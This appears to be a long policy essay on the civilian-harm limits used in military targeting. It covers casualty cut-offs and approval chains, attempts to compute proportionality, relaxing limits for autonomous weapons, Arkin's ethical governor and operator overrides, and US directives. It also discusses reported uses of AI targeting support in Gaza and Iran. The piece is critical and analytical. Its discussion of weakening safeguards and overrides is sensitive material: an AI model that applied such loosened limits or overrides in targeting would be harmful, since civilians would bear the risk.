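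The method also omits passing cars and pedestrians unless someone can predict them with reasonable certainty. It assumes that weapons work as designed, and it does not count secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. Staff do not have to use it for tank guns or for most cannon and rockets fired directly from aircraft. If a bomb cuts a civilian power line and affects nothing else, the result is still "low", because the method does not count hospital patients who later lose electricity.

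An autonomous weapon has no aim point at launch. Staff could draw the hazard area around the whole search zone, as the method allows for a target area without known aim points, but they would then have to include every house in the zone.

The instruction's approach to moving targets is more promising. Staff may draw a circle with the weapon's radius around each civilian building near the target's route, and the estimate is low if they are reasonably confident of hitting the target outside every circle. An autonomous weapon could store the circles as places where it must hold fire. That would protect people in known buildings without requiring the weapon to count anyone, but it would not protect civilians on the road.

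### Who approves the strike

The rules of engagement specify the cut-off value. Under the 2015 instruction, the Secretary of Defense or the president decided on any strike whose estimated civilian harm exceeded that value, unless they had delegated the decision.

Suppose a strike is expected to kill three civilians. In this hypothetical chain of command, the strike commander may approve strikes whose expected civilian deaths are within the cut-off, the theatre commander may approve those that exceed it by up to two, and the Secretary of Defense decides the rest.

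| Cut-off | Expected deaths above the cut-off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Secretary of Defense |
| 2 | 1 | Theatre commander |
| 5 | None | Strike commander |

Each row has the same target and expected harm, so the cut-off does not affect whether the strike is lawful. Three deaths might be proportionate if the gun is about to destroy a company of soldiers, and excessive if it has broken down far behind the front. The strike commander must still refuse a disproportionate attack when the cut-off is 5, and the Secretary may approve a proportionate one when it is 0.

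The cut-off also affects what staff do before anyone decides on the strike. If it is 2, choosing a smaller bomb that spares one civilian can keep the decision with the strike commander. The same incentive could lead staff to choose a lower population figure. If the cut-off is 5 and the estimates are 3 by day and 6 at night, the method allows the strike with the restriction "day attack only".

### From Kandahar to the end of the cut-off

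Defense Daily traces the cut-off to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who then ran the Predator drone cell, recalls that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. The general in command wanted to strike, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians, and Omar drove away. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance. Gersten says the main purpose was to stop lawyers and other "second guessers" from challenging a commander whose strike was within the limit.

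Forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had a limit of 30. Defense Daily gives no general figure for Afghanistan. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the value for most targets was zero until the US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. Values also depended on the target. Gersten says the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

Permission to exceed the value could be easy to get. Gersten, who became a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, says he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. By his account, Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Other decisions took hours when there was time for discussion.

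The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful", and gave no supporting data. The instruction that dropped them is classified. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who advises the Dutch organisation PAX, says they have been replaced by civilian harm mitigation, a broader programme of training, tracking casualties, investigating strikes and learning from mistakes.

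### A check or an allowance

A cut-off makes decisions more consistent. Without one, a cautious officer might refer a strike to a superior while a bolder one approves the same strike alone. A cut-off also makes review easier, because an investigator can compare the recorded estimate with the written limit and see whether the right person approved the strike. Finally, it makes governments commit to a limit before a war begins. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, calls the cut-off a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable.

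Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that a lower cut-off means fewer civilian deaths. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures, and simply comparing deaths before and after a rule change could mislead. The US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016, during the battle for Mosul, and fighting in a crowded city kills more civilians under any rules.

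The retired general David Deptula argues that a cut-off of zero is far stricter than the law requires, and that it gives the enemy time to commit atrocities and a reason to hide among civilians. His objection is weaker because the cut-off didn't ban strikes expected to harm civilians. It only sent the decision to someone more senior, so how much it helped the enemy depended on how fast that person answered.

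The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey objects to using a number at all, arguing in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that a cut-off treats a set number of civilian deaths as tolerable. The legal test is whether the harm is excessive for one particular attack, but a commander who sees an estimate below the limit may approve the strike without making that judgement. The first figure a commander sees can also anchor later judgement, even when new information points elsewhere.

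*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War. It adds that attackers must take every available precaution before and while weighing harm against advantage. A commander who expects a strike to kill 3 civilians, under a cut-off of 5, must therefore still look for a way to kill none.

Dorsey worries more about AI-based decision support. Such software can use past strikes to estimate harm and present the result as an optimised answer, which discourages people from questioning it. It can also propose targets faster than staff can check them. She cites Israel's reported use of both such software and cut-offs in Gaza.

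A cut-off limits the expected civilian deaths from each strike but not the total, which rises with the pace of strikes. Suppose a force makes 5 strikes a week, each expected to kill 4 civilians, under a cut-off of 5. That is 20 expected deaths a week. If software raises the pace to 100 strikes a week, the total is 400, and still no strike is referred to a higher authority. The effect of errors also grows with the pace. If a population table gives half the true density, every estimate that uses it is too low, and a cut-off of 5 in effect becomes a cut-off of 10.

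Dorsey does not report an experiment showing that commanders read cut-offs as permission, but Gersten's account gives her some support because he describes a number meant to end arguments about a strike. Her criticism applies most strongly to high cut-offs. A cut-off of zero leaves no allowance to use up, and it sends every strike expected to cause a civilian casualty to someone who has to defend the decision. A cut-off is probably best used as a low trigger for a second opinion, with a separate limit on total expected harm over a week or a campaign.

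### How estimates compared with deaths

A cut-off can only be as good as the estimates it relies on, and the public evidence about those estimates is poor. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years working on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile predicted deaths with actual deaths. Investigators used to visit strike sites in Afghanistan, but he says this stopped in 2015. For targeting in Iraq in 2003, he and his colleagues used old census figures. He thinks errors could lead commanders to hold back unnecessarily in some cases and use too much force in others.

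The Pentagon told Defense Daily that civilian casualties have too many causes for it to isolate the effect of one tool. Larry Lewis of CNA strongly disagrees, saying that predicted and actual harm differ and that the Pentagon needs statistics on the difference to correct its tools. The Pentagon may be right that it can't measure how many lives the software saves, but comparing each estimate with the number of people later found dead or injured is simpler.

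Estimates of civilian harm can be far too low. On 17 March 2017, US forces dropped a guided bomb with a delayed fuze on a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

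The estimate for that strike left out people nobody had seen and a secondary explosion, which the method does not count. If the estimate was near zero, a lower cut-off would not have sent the decision to a higher level of command. The strike shows that there may be a small chance of very many deaths even when the estimate is low, but one disaster is not enough to tell whether estimates are usually too low.

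### Could a machine compute proportionality?

The US method stops at the casualty count and leaves the comparison with military advantage to the commander. Some researchers have tried to turn the comparison itself into a calculation. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe a hypothetical system that would attack only if

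expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ *R*

where *R* is the highest ratio that is not excessive. (They call it *p*, the letter used above for the probability of a correct identification.)

The system would list the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method. It would predict the possible results of each attack and their probabilities, then score every result for military advantage and civilian harm. People would score many example results, and a statistical model would learn to reproduce their scores. The system would multiply the scores by the probabilities to get each attack's expected military advantage and civilian harm. Fixed rules would then discard attacks that break a treaty, miss the commander's goals, exceed *R* or cause avoidable harm. The system would rank the rest by military advantage.

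Suppose *R* is 0.1. A large bomb scores 40 for advantage and 6 for harm, a ratio of 0.15, so the system rejects it. A smaller bomb scores 36 and 3, a ratio of about 0.08, and passes. If the people who supplied the examples had given civilian lives twice the weight, the smaller bomb's ratio would be about 0.17 and it would fail too, which would change the legality of the strike without any change on the battlefield.

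People must therefore make the most important judgements: how much a destroyed gun is worth, how a death compares with an injury or a ruined home, and how much harm is excessive. Kwik and colleagues accept that commanders do not naturally put these things into numbers. They propose rules for the legal tests that others can inspect, but allow an opaque neural network to produce the scores. An investigator could then see that a strike passed at 0.08, but not why the expected deaths scored only 3.

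The formulas have other problems. An average treats one certain death and a 1% chance of a hundred deaths as equal, though a commander might reasonably refuse the second risk. The rule for minimising harm selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, so an attack with harm of 3 and advantage of 40 would rank above one with harm of 1 and advantage of 10. Kwik and colleagues reason that the law lets attackers consider how much advantage they would lose by taking a precaution, but their rule could still select the deadlier attack when the smaller advantage would have been enough.

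They have neither built nor tested the system, and offer it only to show that the rules could be written as a program. Zurek and van Engers also wrote *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) with Taylor Woodcock and Magdalena Pacholska, which presents a similar weighing model for software that advises a human. Woodcock later concluded, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication* (2023), that such software currently cannot make the contextual and value judgements that proportionality requires.

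*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) addresses a narrower problem, estimating the civilian harm from attacking an enemy's AI system, for example with malware. Its model does not choose targets. It records how the AI system connects to civilian services, how far the damage might spread, how long it might last, and how severe and likely it would be.

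Rules then turn these entries into warnings. One rule flags a risk when the target's data quality is 0.5 or less and the attack would cause collateral damage. Another recommends measures to reduce the harm when its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe". In the only example, which is invented, a military system shares computers with civilian emergency services. The target's data quality is 0.45 and the probability of severe harm is 0.81, so the model recommends a measure such as delaying the attack until someone can separate the civilian systems.

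Anyone can trace which rule produced the warning, which is an advantage over an unexplained score. But a 70% chance of severe harm would not trigger the second rule, and Maathuis and Cools do not justify setting its threshold at 75%. A person still has to choose the thresholds, classify the harm as severe, judge the military advantage and decide whether to attack.

Machines can help with the parts of a proportionality assessment that have a correct answer, such as how far fragments travel or how many people are usually in a school at noon. An autonomous weapon could also apply a ratio that people had set before launch. It would be misleading to call that a proportionality judgement, because the ratio would reflect what those people thought about examples, not about the attack in progress.

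### Records that would settle it

The most useful data would be a record of each strike with the estimate, the cut-off, the weapon, the time of day and the number of civilians investigators later found dead or injured. Investigators would have to visit a random sample of sites, including those where nobody had reported harm. A few hundred cases could show whether estimates are too low and whether the error is larger at night or in cities.

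The same files could show whether staff lower their estimates to stay within the limit. If the limit is 5 and many strikes have estimates of 4 or 5 while few have 6, staff may have switched to less destructive weapons, or they may have lowered the figures. If the strikes at or just under the limit killed more civilians than predicted and the others did not, staff probably lowered the figures.

Dorsey's claim needs to be tested by experiment. Researchers could ask officers to judge the same hypothetical strikes, showing only half the officers a cut-off of 5 expected civilian deaths. If those officers approved more low-value strikes with 4 expected deaths than the others did, they would be treating the cut-off as an allowance.

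To test whether proportionality can be computed, researchers could ask experienced commanders and military lawyers from several countries to judge the same cases independently. If their judgements mostly agreed, developers could train a model on them and others could check it against new cases. If the judgements differed widely, more data would not reveal the right value of *R*, and a government would have to choose one and defend it.

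## When may a commander relax a limit?

Whatever limits a government chooses, commanders in a hard fight will want to loosen some of them. To help a company under fire, a commander could lower an autonomous weapon's threshold for identifying a target, let a more junior officer approve the launch, accept more expected civilian casualties, extend the search zone over a village, or skip a ten-minute check. Any of these may be lawful in the right circumstances, but the law limits how far a commander can go with each.

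| Way of relaxing a limit | What policy can allow | What the law still forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a software setting | A lower target threshold or a higher civilian-detection threshold | Attacking an object despite serious doubt that it is military |
| Lowering the rank that must approve | A captain takes a decision that used to need a general | A disproportionate attack, whoever approves it |
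| Raising the casualty cut-off value | More strikes go ahead without a decision from higher up | An attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive, even if it is below the cut-off |
| Widening the target category or area | Strikes on lawful targets that the force used to spare | Adding civilian objects to the target profiles, or treating everything in a zone as a target |
| Shortening review | Fewer signatures and quicker legal advice | Leaving out checks and precautions that are feasible |

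A commander's freedom to relax a limit also depends on whether a place is on the planners' no-strike list or their restricted list. A commander may take a protected place off the no-strike list only if the facts have changed, for example because an enemy gun crew is firing from a hospital's grounds. The attacker must then normally give a warning and time to comply, and must still count the patients when weighing the harm. The restricted list contains lawful targets that the force has decided to spare or to attack only on certain conditions, such as a bridge it hopes to use later. Whoever imposed the restriction may lift it for any good military reason.

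A weapon's software may store both lists as map coordinates where the weapon must hold fire. An operator who clears those areas to help the company could remove the clinic's protection along with the bridge's. The software should therefore store the reason for each entry and require higher authority to remove a protected place.

When different limits are relaxed, even slightly, the effects on risk multiply. Suppose a weapon passes 25 civilian trucks per flight and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it mistakes a truck for a target about once every four flights. One officer lowers the target threshold, which doubles the false-alarm rate. Another doubles the search zone, which doubles the number of trucks. The weapon now makes one such mistake per flight on average, four times as many as before, although each officer's change alone would only have doubled the number.

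When people decide each strike, a commander can relax a limit for one strike and restore it for the next. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to relax the limit before activation, and the looser limit then applies to everything the weapon encounters until it lands or explodes.

### A safeguard that a person can overrule

Arkin's rule-enforcing software, which he calls the "ethical governor", sits between the software that proposes a shot and the weapon itself. Before the mission, a commander must authorise lethal force and an operator must accept responsibility for its use. The governor then takes each proposed shot through the same steps:

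1. It gathers the evidence about the object, including what it appears to be, how strong the match is, where it is and what stands nearby.
2. It compares this evidence with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the shot would break one, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for an order in the rules of engagement or the mission that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, the governor blocks the shot.
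4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and picks the option that would achieve the military effect with the least harm. If every option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the shot.
5. If the shot has passed every test, the governor gives permission to fire.

A robot may fire only if it has a positive order and no prohibition applies, so it should hold fire when it meets something its programmers never considered. Arkin also added a component that only tightens limits. It compares the actual damage from each strike with the estimated damage, and once the excess passes a set level, it disables some of the robot's weapons until people have reviewed what happened.

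One of his examples is from Afghanistan, where a US drone filmed about 190 Taliban fighters standing in ranks at a funeral in 2006. Commanders did not strike, reportedly because their rules barred attacks on cemeteries. The fighters were lawful targets, so the limit that protected them was largely a matter of policy. A governor with the same rule would have blocked the strike, and a commander who thought the rule was wrong would have needed an override.

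In Arkin's design, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided.

| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | The robot holds fire |
| Hold fire | Override | The robot fires |
| Fire | None | The robot fires |
| Fire | Override | The robot holds fire |

Firing against the governor's decision is the more dangerous of the two overrides, so Arkin makes it harder. The software first shows the operator which prohibition the shot would break. The operator must then identify himself and accept responsibility, and the system records the override under his name for later review. The record gives an investigator a starting point, but it doesn't by itself establish whether the operator is criminally liable.

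If one button were used for both kinds of override, an operator trying to stop a shot could cause one, because the governor might switch from "fire" to "hold" just before he pressed it. Separate commands for firing and holding would prevent this.

A harder problem is that the override applies to legal and policy limits alike. An operator can use the same procedure to set aside the rule on cemeteries, which his superiors could lawfully waive, and a rule against shooting civilians, which nobody can lawfully waive. Designers could confine overrides to policy limits, but the software may get a fact wrong when applying a legal limit, for example by classing an ammunition store as a school. The operator would then be unable to correct the error, even though doing so would not break the law. An override also needs a working link to the weapon, so it cannot be used once jamming has cut that link.

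### A safeguard with no off switch

Scholz and Galliott would give the user less power. In their "minimally just" weapons, no user, whatever their rank, can switch off the software that spares people who surrender and anything marked with the red cross.

The main objection to a fixed safeguard is that some protections can lapse. A hospital may lose its protection if the enemy fires from it and ignores a warning, and a lorry that carries ammunition under a false red cross is a lawful target. A weapon with a fixed safeguard would not attack either. This is less of a drawback than it first seems, because the force can still attack the lorry with a weapon that a person aims, after someone has checked the lorry. But a company with no other support within range would be at a real disadvantage. The weapon could also wrongly spare an enemy gun, for instance if its software misidentified a red and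 white tarpaulin beside the gun as a red cross.

A fixed safeguard makes most sense where the law allows no exceptions. A force may never attack a soldier who has surrendered, however valuable the strike would be, so a safeguard that blocks the attack takes no lawful option from the commander if the weapon recognises the surrender correctly. The case for a fixed safeguard is weaker for buildings, because their legal status depends on how people are using them. Arkin's arrangement, in which the weapon refuses to strike and explains why but a named person can override it, fits the law better for buildings, provided someone reads the log.

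Even if no user can switch the safeguard off, the manufacturer or the defence ministry may be able to remove it with an update. US policy now directly affects which of them can do this.

### What US policy requires

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Testers must check the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and retest it after software changes. The department aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which it distinguishes from the lowest possible risk, but it sets no figure for what is acceptable.

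Most new autonomous weapons need two senior reviews. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

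These reviews limit what a commander can relax in the field. Commanders must use a weapon in the way its designers and testers intended. If a change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets takes it substantially outside what the reviewers approved, they must approve the new version. Without that approval, a commander could not add trucks to the targets of a weapon approved only for self-propelled guns. The directive does not specify whether lowering the target threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 counts as a substantial change, so a unit could treat it as an ordinary adjustment.

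The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement still apply, but the waiver has no set expiry date and the directive does not define urgency.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 text, told reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks. Both descriptions fit the text, which regulates how officials approve weapons and leaves most decisions about their use to commanders.

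President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public, although the department may have issued one without announcing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can check.

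The memorandum also affects safeguards that users cannot switch off. It requires officials to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system on which US forces depend. A safeguard that only the manufacturer could lift would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. A safeguard controlled by the Pentagon would not conflict with it, but the government could then remove that safeguard whenever it chose.

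Other changes in 2026 favoured speed. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. The text is unpublished, but Bloomberg reviewed it for a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says US forces may need fully autonomous systems. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

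A memo on counter-drone weapons that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September shortens review without changing the rules on use. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Arkin's design makes the person who wants to fire against a limit put his name to the decision, whereas Hegseth's memo puts that burden on the person who refuses. Placing the burden there is defensible for weapons that shoot down drones, where delay can kill soldiers and few civilians are in the way, but it would be a poor model for weapons that search for targets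 among houses.

### Deveraux's rules for commanders

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that existing US policy covers the development of autonomous weapons much better than their use. He found the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in the short policy directive and thinks commanders need something more definite. He proposes four sets of rules, covering certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

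To be certified, the people who plan and launch these weapons must train and qualify on them. Deveraux would consider the requirement for human judgement met once a certified staff has planned a lawful attack. He warns against reserving the authority to release these weapons for the highest ranks. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones.

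He suggests a checklist for restrictions, on which staff would record the flight path, the area where the weapon may attack, how long it may operate without human contact, and why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. But he opposes a general rule that permits only easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, because it would make the weapons less useful. After an unintended attack, investigators would examine the whole mission and enter the results in a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

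The checklist would be an improvement, because a commander would have to record any decision to widen the area or extend the flight before doing so. Deveraux's treatment of emergencies is less convincing. He says attackers need less certainty about a target when the enemy is overrunning a position, but he sets no minimum. He also lists extreme danger as one possible reason for using an autonomous weapon at all. A single emergency could then justify both launching a weapon that nobody can supervise and accepting less certainty about its targets.

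Deveraux's own historical material gives a reason for caution. In the 1990s the US military developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying weapon that searched an area for vehicles. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who says the tests succeeded but leaders never fielded the weapon. They feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. Commanders who do not know where a gun is are likely to want a larger search area and a longer mission.

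### Cuts to the US civilian-harm programme

A force can also weaken its limits by removing the people who apply them. In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, approved a plan for reducing civilian harm. It provided for a centre of expertise to advise commanders and common procedures for investigating reported deaths. Hegseth has since overseen the dismantling of such efforts, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. He has also complained of "stupid rules of engagement". The article gives no staff or budget figures that would show the size of the cuts.

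The revised targeting doctrine contains new material on civilian harm. The Pentagon adopted it weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. But better doctrine has little effect if commands lack the staff to update no-strike lists, investigate deaths and pass on the lessons. Without those people, a commander could obey every written limit while relying on older information and hearing fewer objections.

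### Gaza after 7 October 2023

The most detailed public account of a force relaxing its limits concerns Israel's war in Gaza. The systems used there were decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. They recommended targets, and humans approved the strikes. +972 Magazine, which published the main allegations, also said that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. According to his investigation, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, the army decided in the first weeks of the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative Lavender had marked. It had previously authorised no civilian deaths when targeting low-ranking militants.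 On several occasions it approved the deaths of more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander.

Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, the army also moved the decision down the ranks, authorising mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of military targets at a risk to as many as 20 civilians. The New York Times reported this, according to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped to choose or check targets.

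One of Abraham's sources said officers usually spent only about 20 seconds reviewing a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, according to Longreads (2024). They did not have to examine the raw intelligence. Yet the army reportedly knew that about 10% of the people Lavender marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing, a figure that Common Dreams also relays. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family.

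A 10% error rate is especially serious when each strike may kill many bystanders. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on supposed junior operatives, each with an estimate of 15 civilian deaths. If 10% of the identifications are wrong and the bystander estimates are right, 100 strikes kill 1,600 civilians, including the 100 people misidentified, and no fighters. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike stops none of those strikes, because the estimate assumes that the identification is correct. Checking that the target is male catches only the errors in which Lavender has marked a woman.

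Israel disputes much of this account. The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians and uses civilians as human shields. It said its forces attack only military targets and follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it said it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive. According to The Conversation, it also described Lavender as "simply a database" and denied using AI to identify operatives. Country News reported that the military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, but said its forces had kept to the law.

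The loosening is not in dispute. The specific numbers rest largely on anonymous sources, although two separate investigations found a limit of about 20. Other evidence also suggests looser limits. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That count cannot show how many deaths the officers expected, or whether they had judged the target valuable enough. According to Just Security, Israeli officials also said that forces were now hitting targets they would once have considered too unimportant to justify the risk to civilians.

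If the reports are accurate, Israel raised the limit on civilian deaths, lowered the rank needed to approve a strike, widened the category of targets and shortened review at about the same time. A standing limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths does not by itself prove that a particular strike was disproportionate. But someone has to compare the harm to civilians with the military advantage of each strike, and an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is a man has not made that comparison. Unless another officer made it, the army used the limit in place of the legal judgement.

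The US directive on autonomous weapons would not cover a system like Lavender, because it does not apply to software that is not a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Even then, the directive would not cover such a system as long as a person approves each strike, however quickly.

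### When a reason is good enough

Commanders usually justify relaxing a limit by citing self-defence, the value of the target, better information or the need for more targets. Schmitt and Schauss's threshold for how certain an attacker must be helps to test these reasons. In its simplest form, it is *H* / (*H* + *A*), where *H* is the possible harm and *A* is the military value. If *H* is three times *A*, the attacker must be more than 75% certain.

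Self-defence can raise *A*. If a gun is worth twice as much to destroy while it is shelling the company, the required certainty falls from 75% to 60%. This lower setting is justified only for the gun that is firing, but a weapon launched with it will also apply it to a silent object five kilometres away. A commander who relies on self-defence should therefore confine the weapon to the area the shells are coming from and have the setting lapse when the shelling stops. A weapon without a link cannot be told that the shelling has stopped, so it needs a short timer to end the lower setting.

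A high-value target also raises *A*, but a target's importance does not make its identification more certain. A report that a brigade commander is in a house may be as unreliable as a report about a private, and staff are more tempted to believe it. They should therefore estimate how certain the identification is before they discuss the target's value.

Better information is the best of these grounds because it can justify a looser setting without exposing civilians to more risk. If a drone crew has watched a zone and found that half its trucks are military rather than one in a hundred, the force could lower the target threshold and still hit fewer civilians per strike than before. The information has to be new and independent, so a second analyst looking at the same picture adds little.

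A need for more targets does not by itself justify relaxing a limit, because it makes no identification more certain and no strike more valuable. Further strikes are usually less valuable, because a force that has already struck the most important targets has to move on to lesser ones. If a junior fighter is worth a third as much as the earlier targets and the possible harm is the same, the required certainty rises from 75% to 90%. The Gaza reports describe checks weakening as the target list grew. In a Washington Post report republished by the NZ Herald, people familiar with the Israeli military said it had greatly expanded the number of civilian casualties it would accept. Some thought automation had made this possible by producing targets so quickly.

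A commander in a large war may argue that striking too few targets would lose it. If so, the targets have more military value than they appear to, and the commander can make that case for each type of target, but a daily quota is not evidence for it.

### Records that would show whether a relaxation was justified

Commanders are legally judged on what they knew at the time, so staff have to write down the reason for relaxing a limit before the strike. A useful entry would contain the old and new limits, the name and rank of the person who made the change, the time of the change, the reason, the supporting evidence and when the change lapses. The files should also include requests that commanders refused, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the approval process ever blocks any.

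The US Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository for failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

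Monitoring after deployment is patchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

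Good records would make changes to software settings unusually easy to check. Suppose a force lowers a target threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 and the weapons transmit or store what they detect. Analysts can rerun the software on the saved data at 0.95 and find the strikes that happened only because of the change. If there were 40 such strikes and the scores were well calibrated, about two to four should have hit civilian objects. If analysts find that 12 did, the scores were misleading and the lower threshold was much more dangerous than the commander had reason to believe.

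Nobody can replay a change of rank, cut-off or review time in this way. Investigators would have to compare strikes on similar targets in similar places before and after the change, and visit a random sample of the sites. For a claim of self-defence, they could compare when the enemy fired with when the looser limit was in force. If the shelling lasted an hour and the limit stayed loose for three weeks, self-defence explains the looser limit only for the first hour.

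## Does a human check protect civilians when time is short?

Commanders justify short reviews by saying there was no time for longer ones. Sometimes the enemy sets the deadline, as when a ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. In other cases a headquarters sets it because it wants more targets struck per day. The headquarters can then allow more time for each review by starting earlier, assigning more reviewers or striking fewer targets.

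The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how quickly militaries can choose to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software. The total reached 13,000 after a month. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* counts about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the United States wants to be able to make 1,000 strikes in an hour.

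A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers working in parallel can spend longer than that on each. The average time available per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of targets.

| Pace | One target every | Time for each target with 20 reviewers at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
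| 900 in 12 hours | 48 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 13,000 in 30 days | 3 minutes 19 seconds | 66 minutes |
| 1,000 in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, citing The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, says that about 20 people using Maven now do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. If those 20 people spent six hours on 1,000 targets, each target got about seven minutes of one person's time.

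A force that strikes a thousand targets a day can still review each one for half an hour if it keeps about 20 reviewers on duty around the clock. The number of targets did not require the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza. A force that chooses when to start a war can also review fixed targets for months beforehand.

Human review is harder when targets move. If satellites and software find 1,000 vehicles in a few minutes, and each of 20 reviewers spends 29 minutes per vehicle, the last vehicle waits about 24 hours. A gun battery near the end of that queue, which normally moves after half an hour, will have left before anyone looks at its picture.

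### Minutes and seconds in air defence

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight was 27 minutes late and climbed along a commercial air route that passed over the ship.

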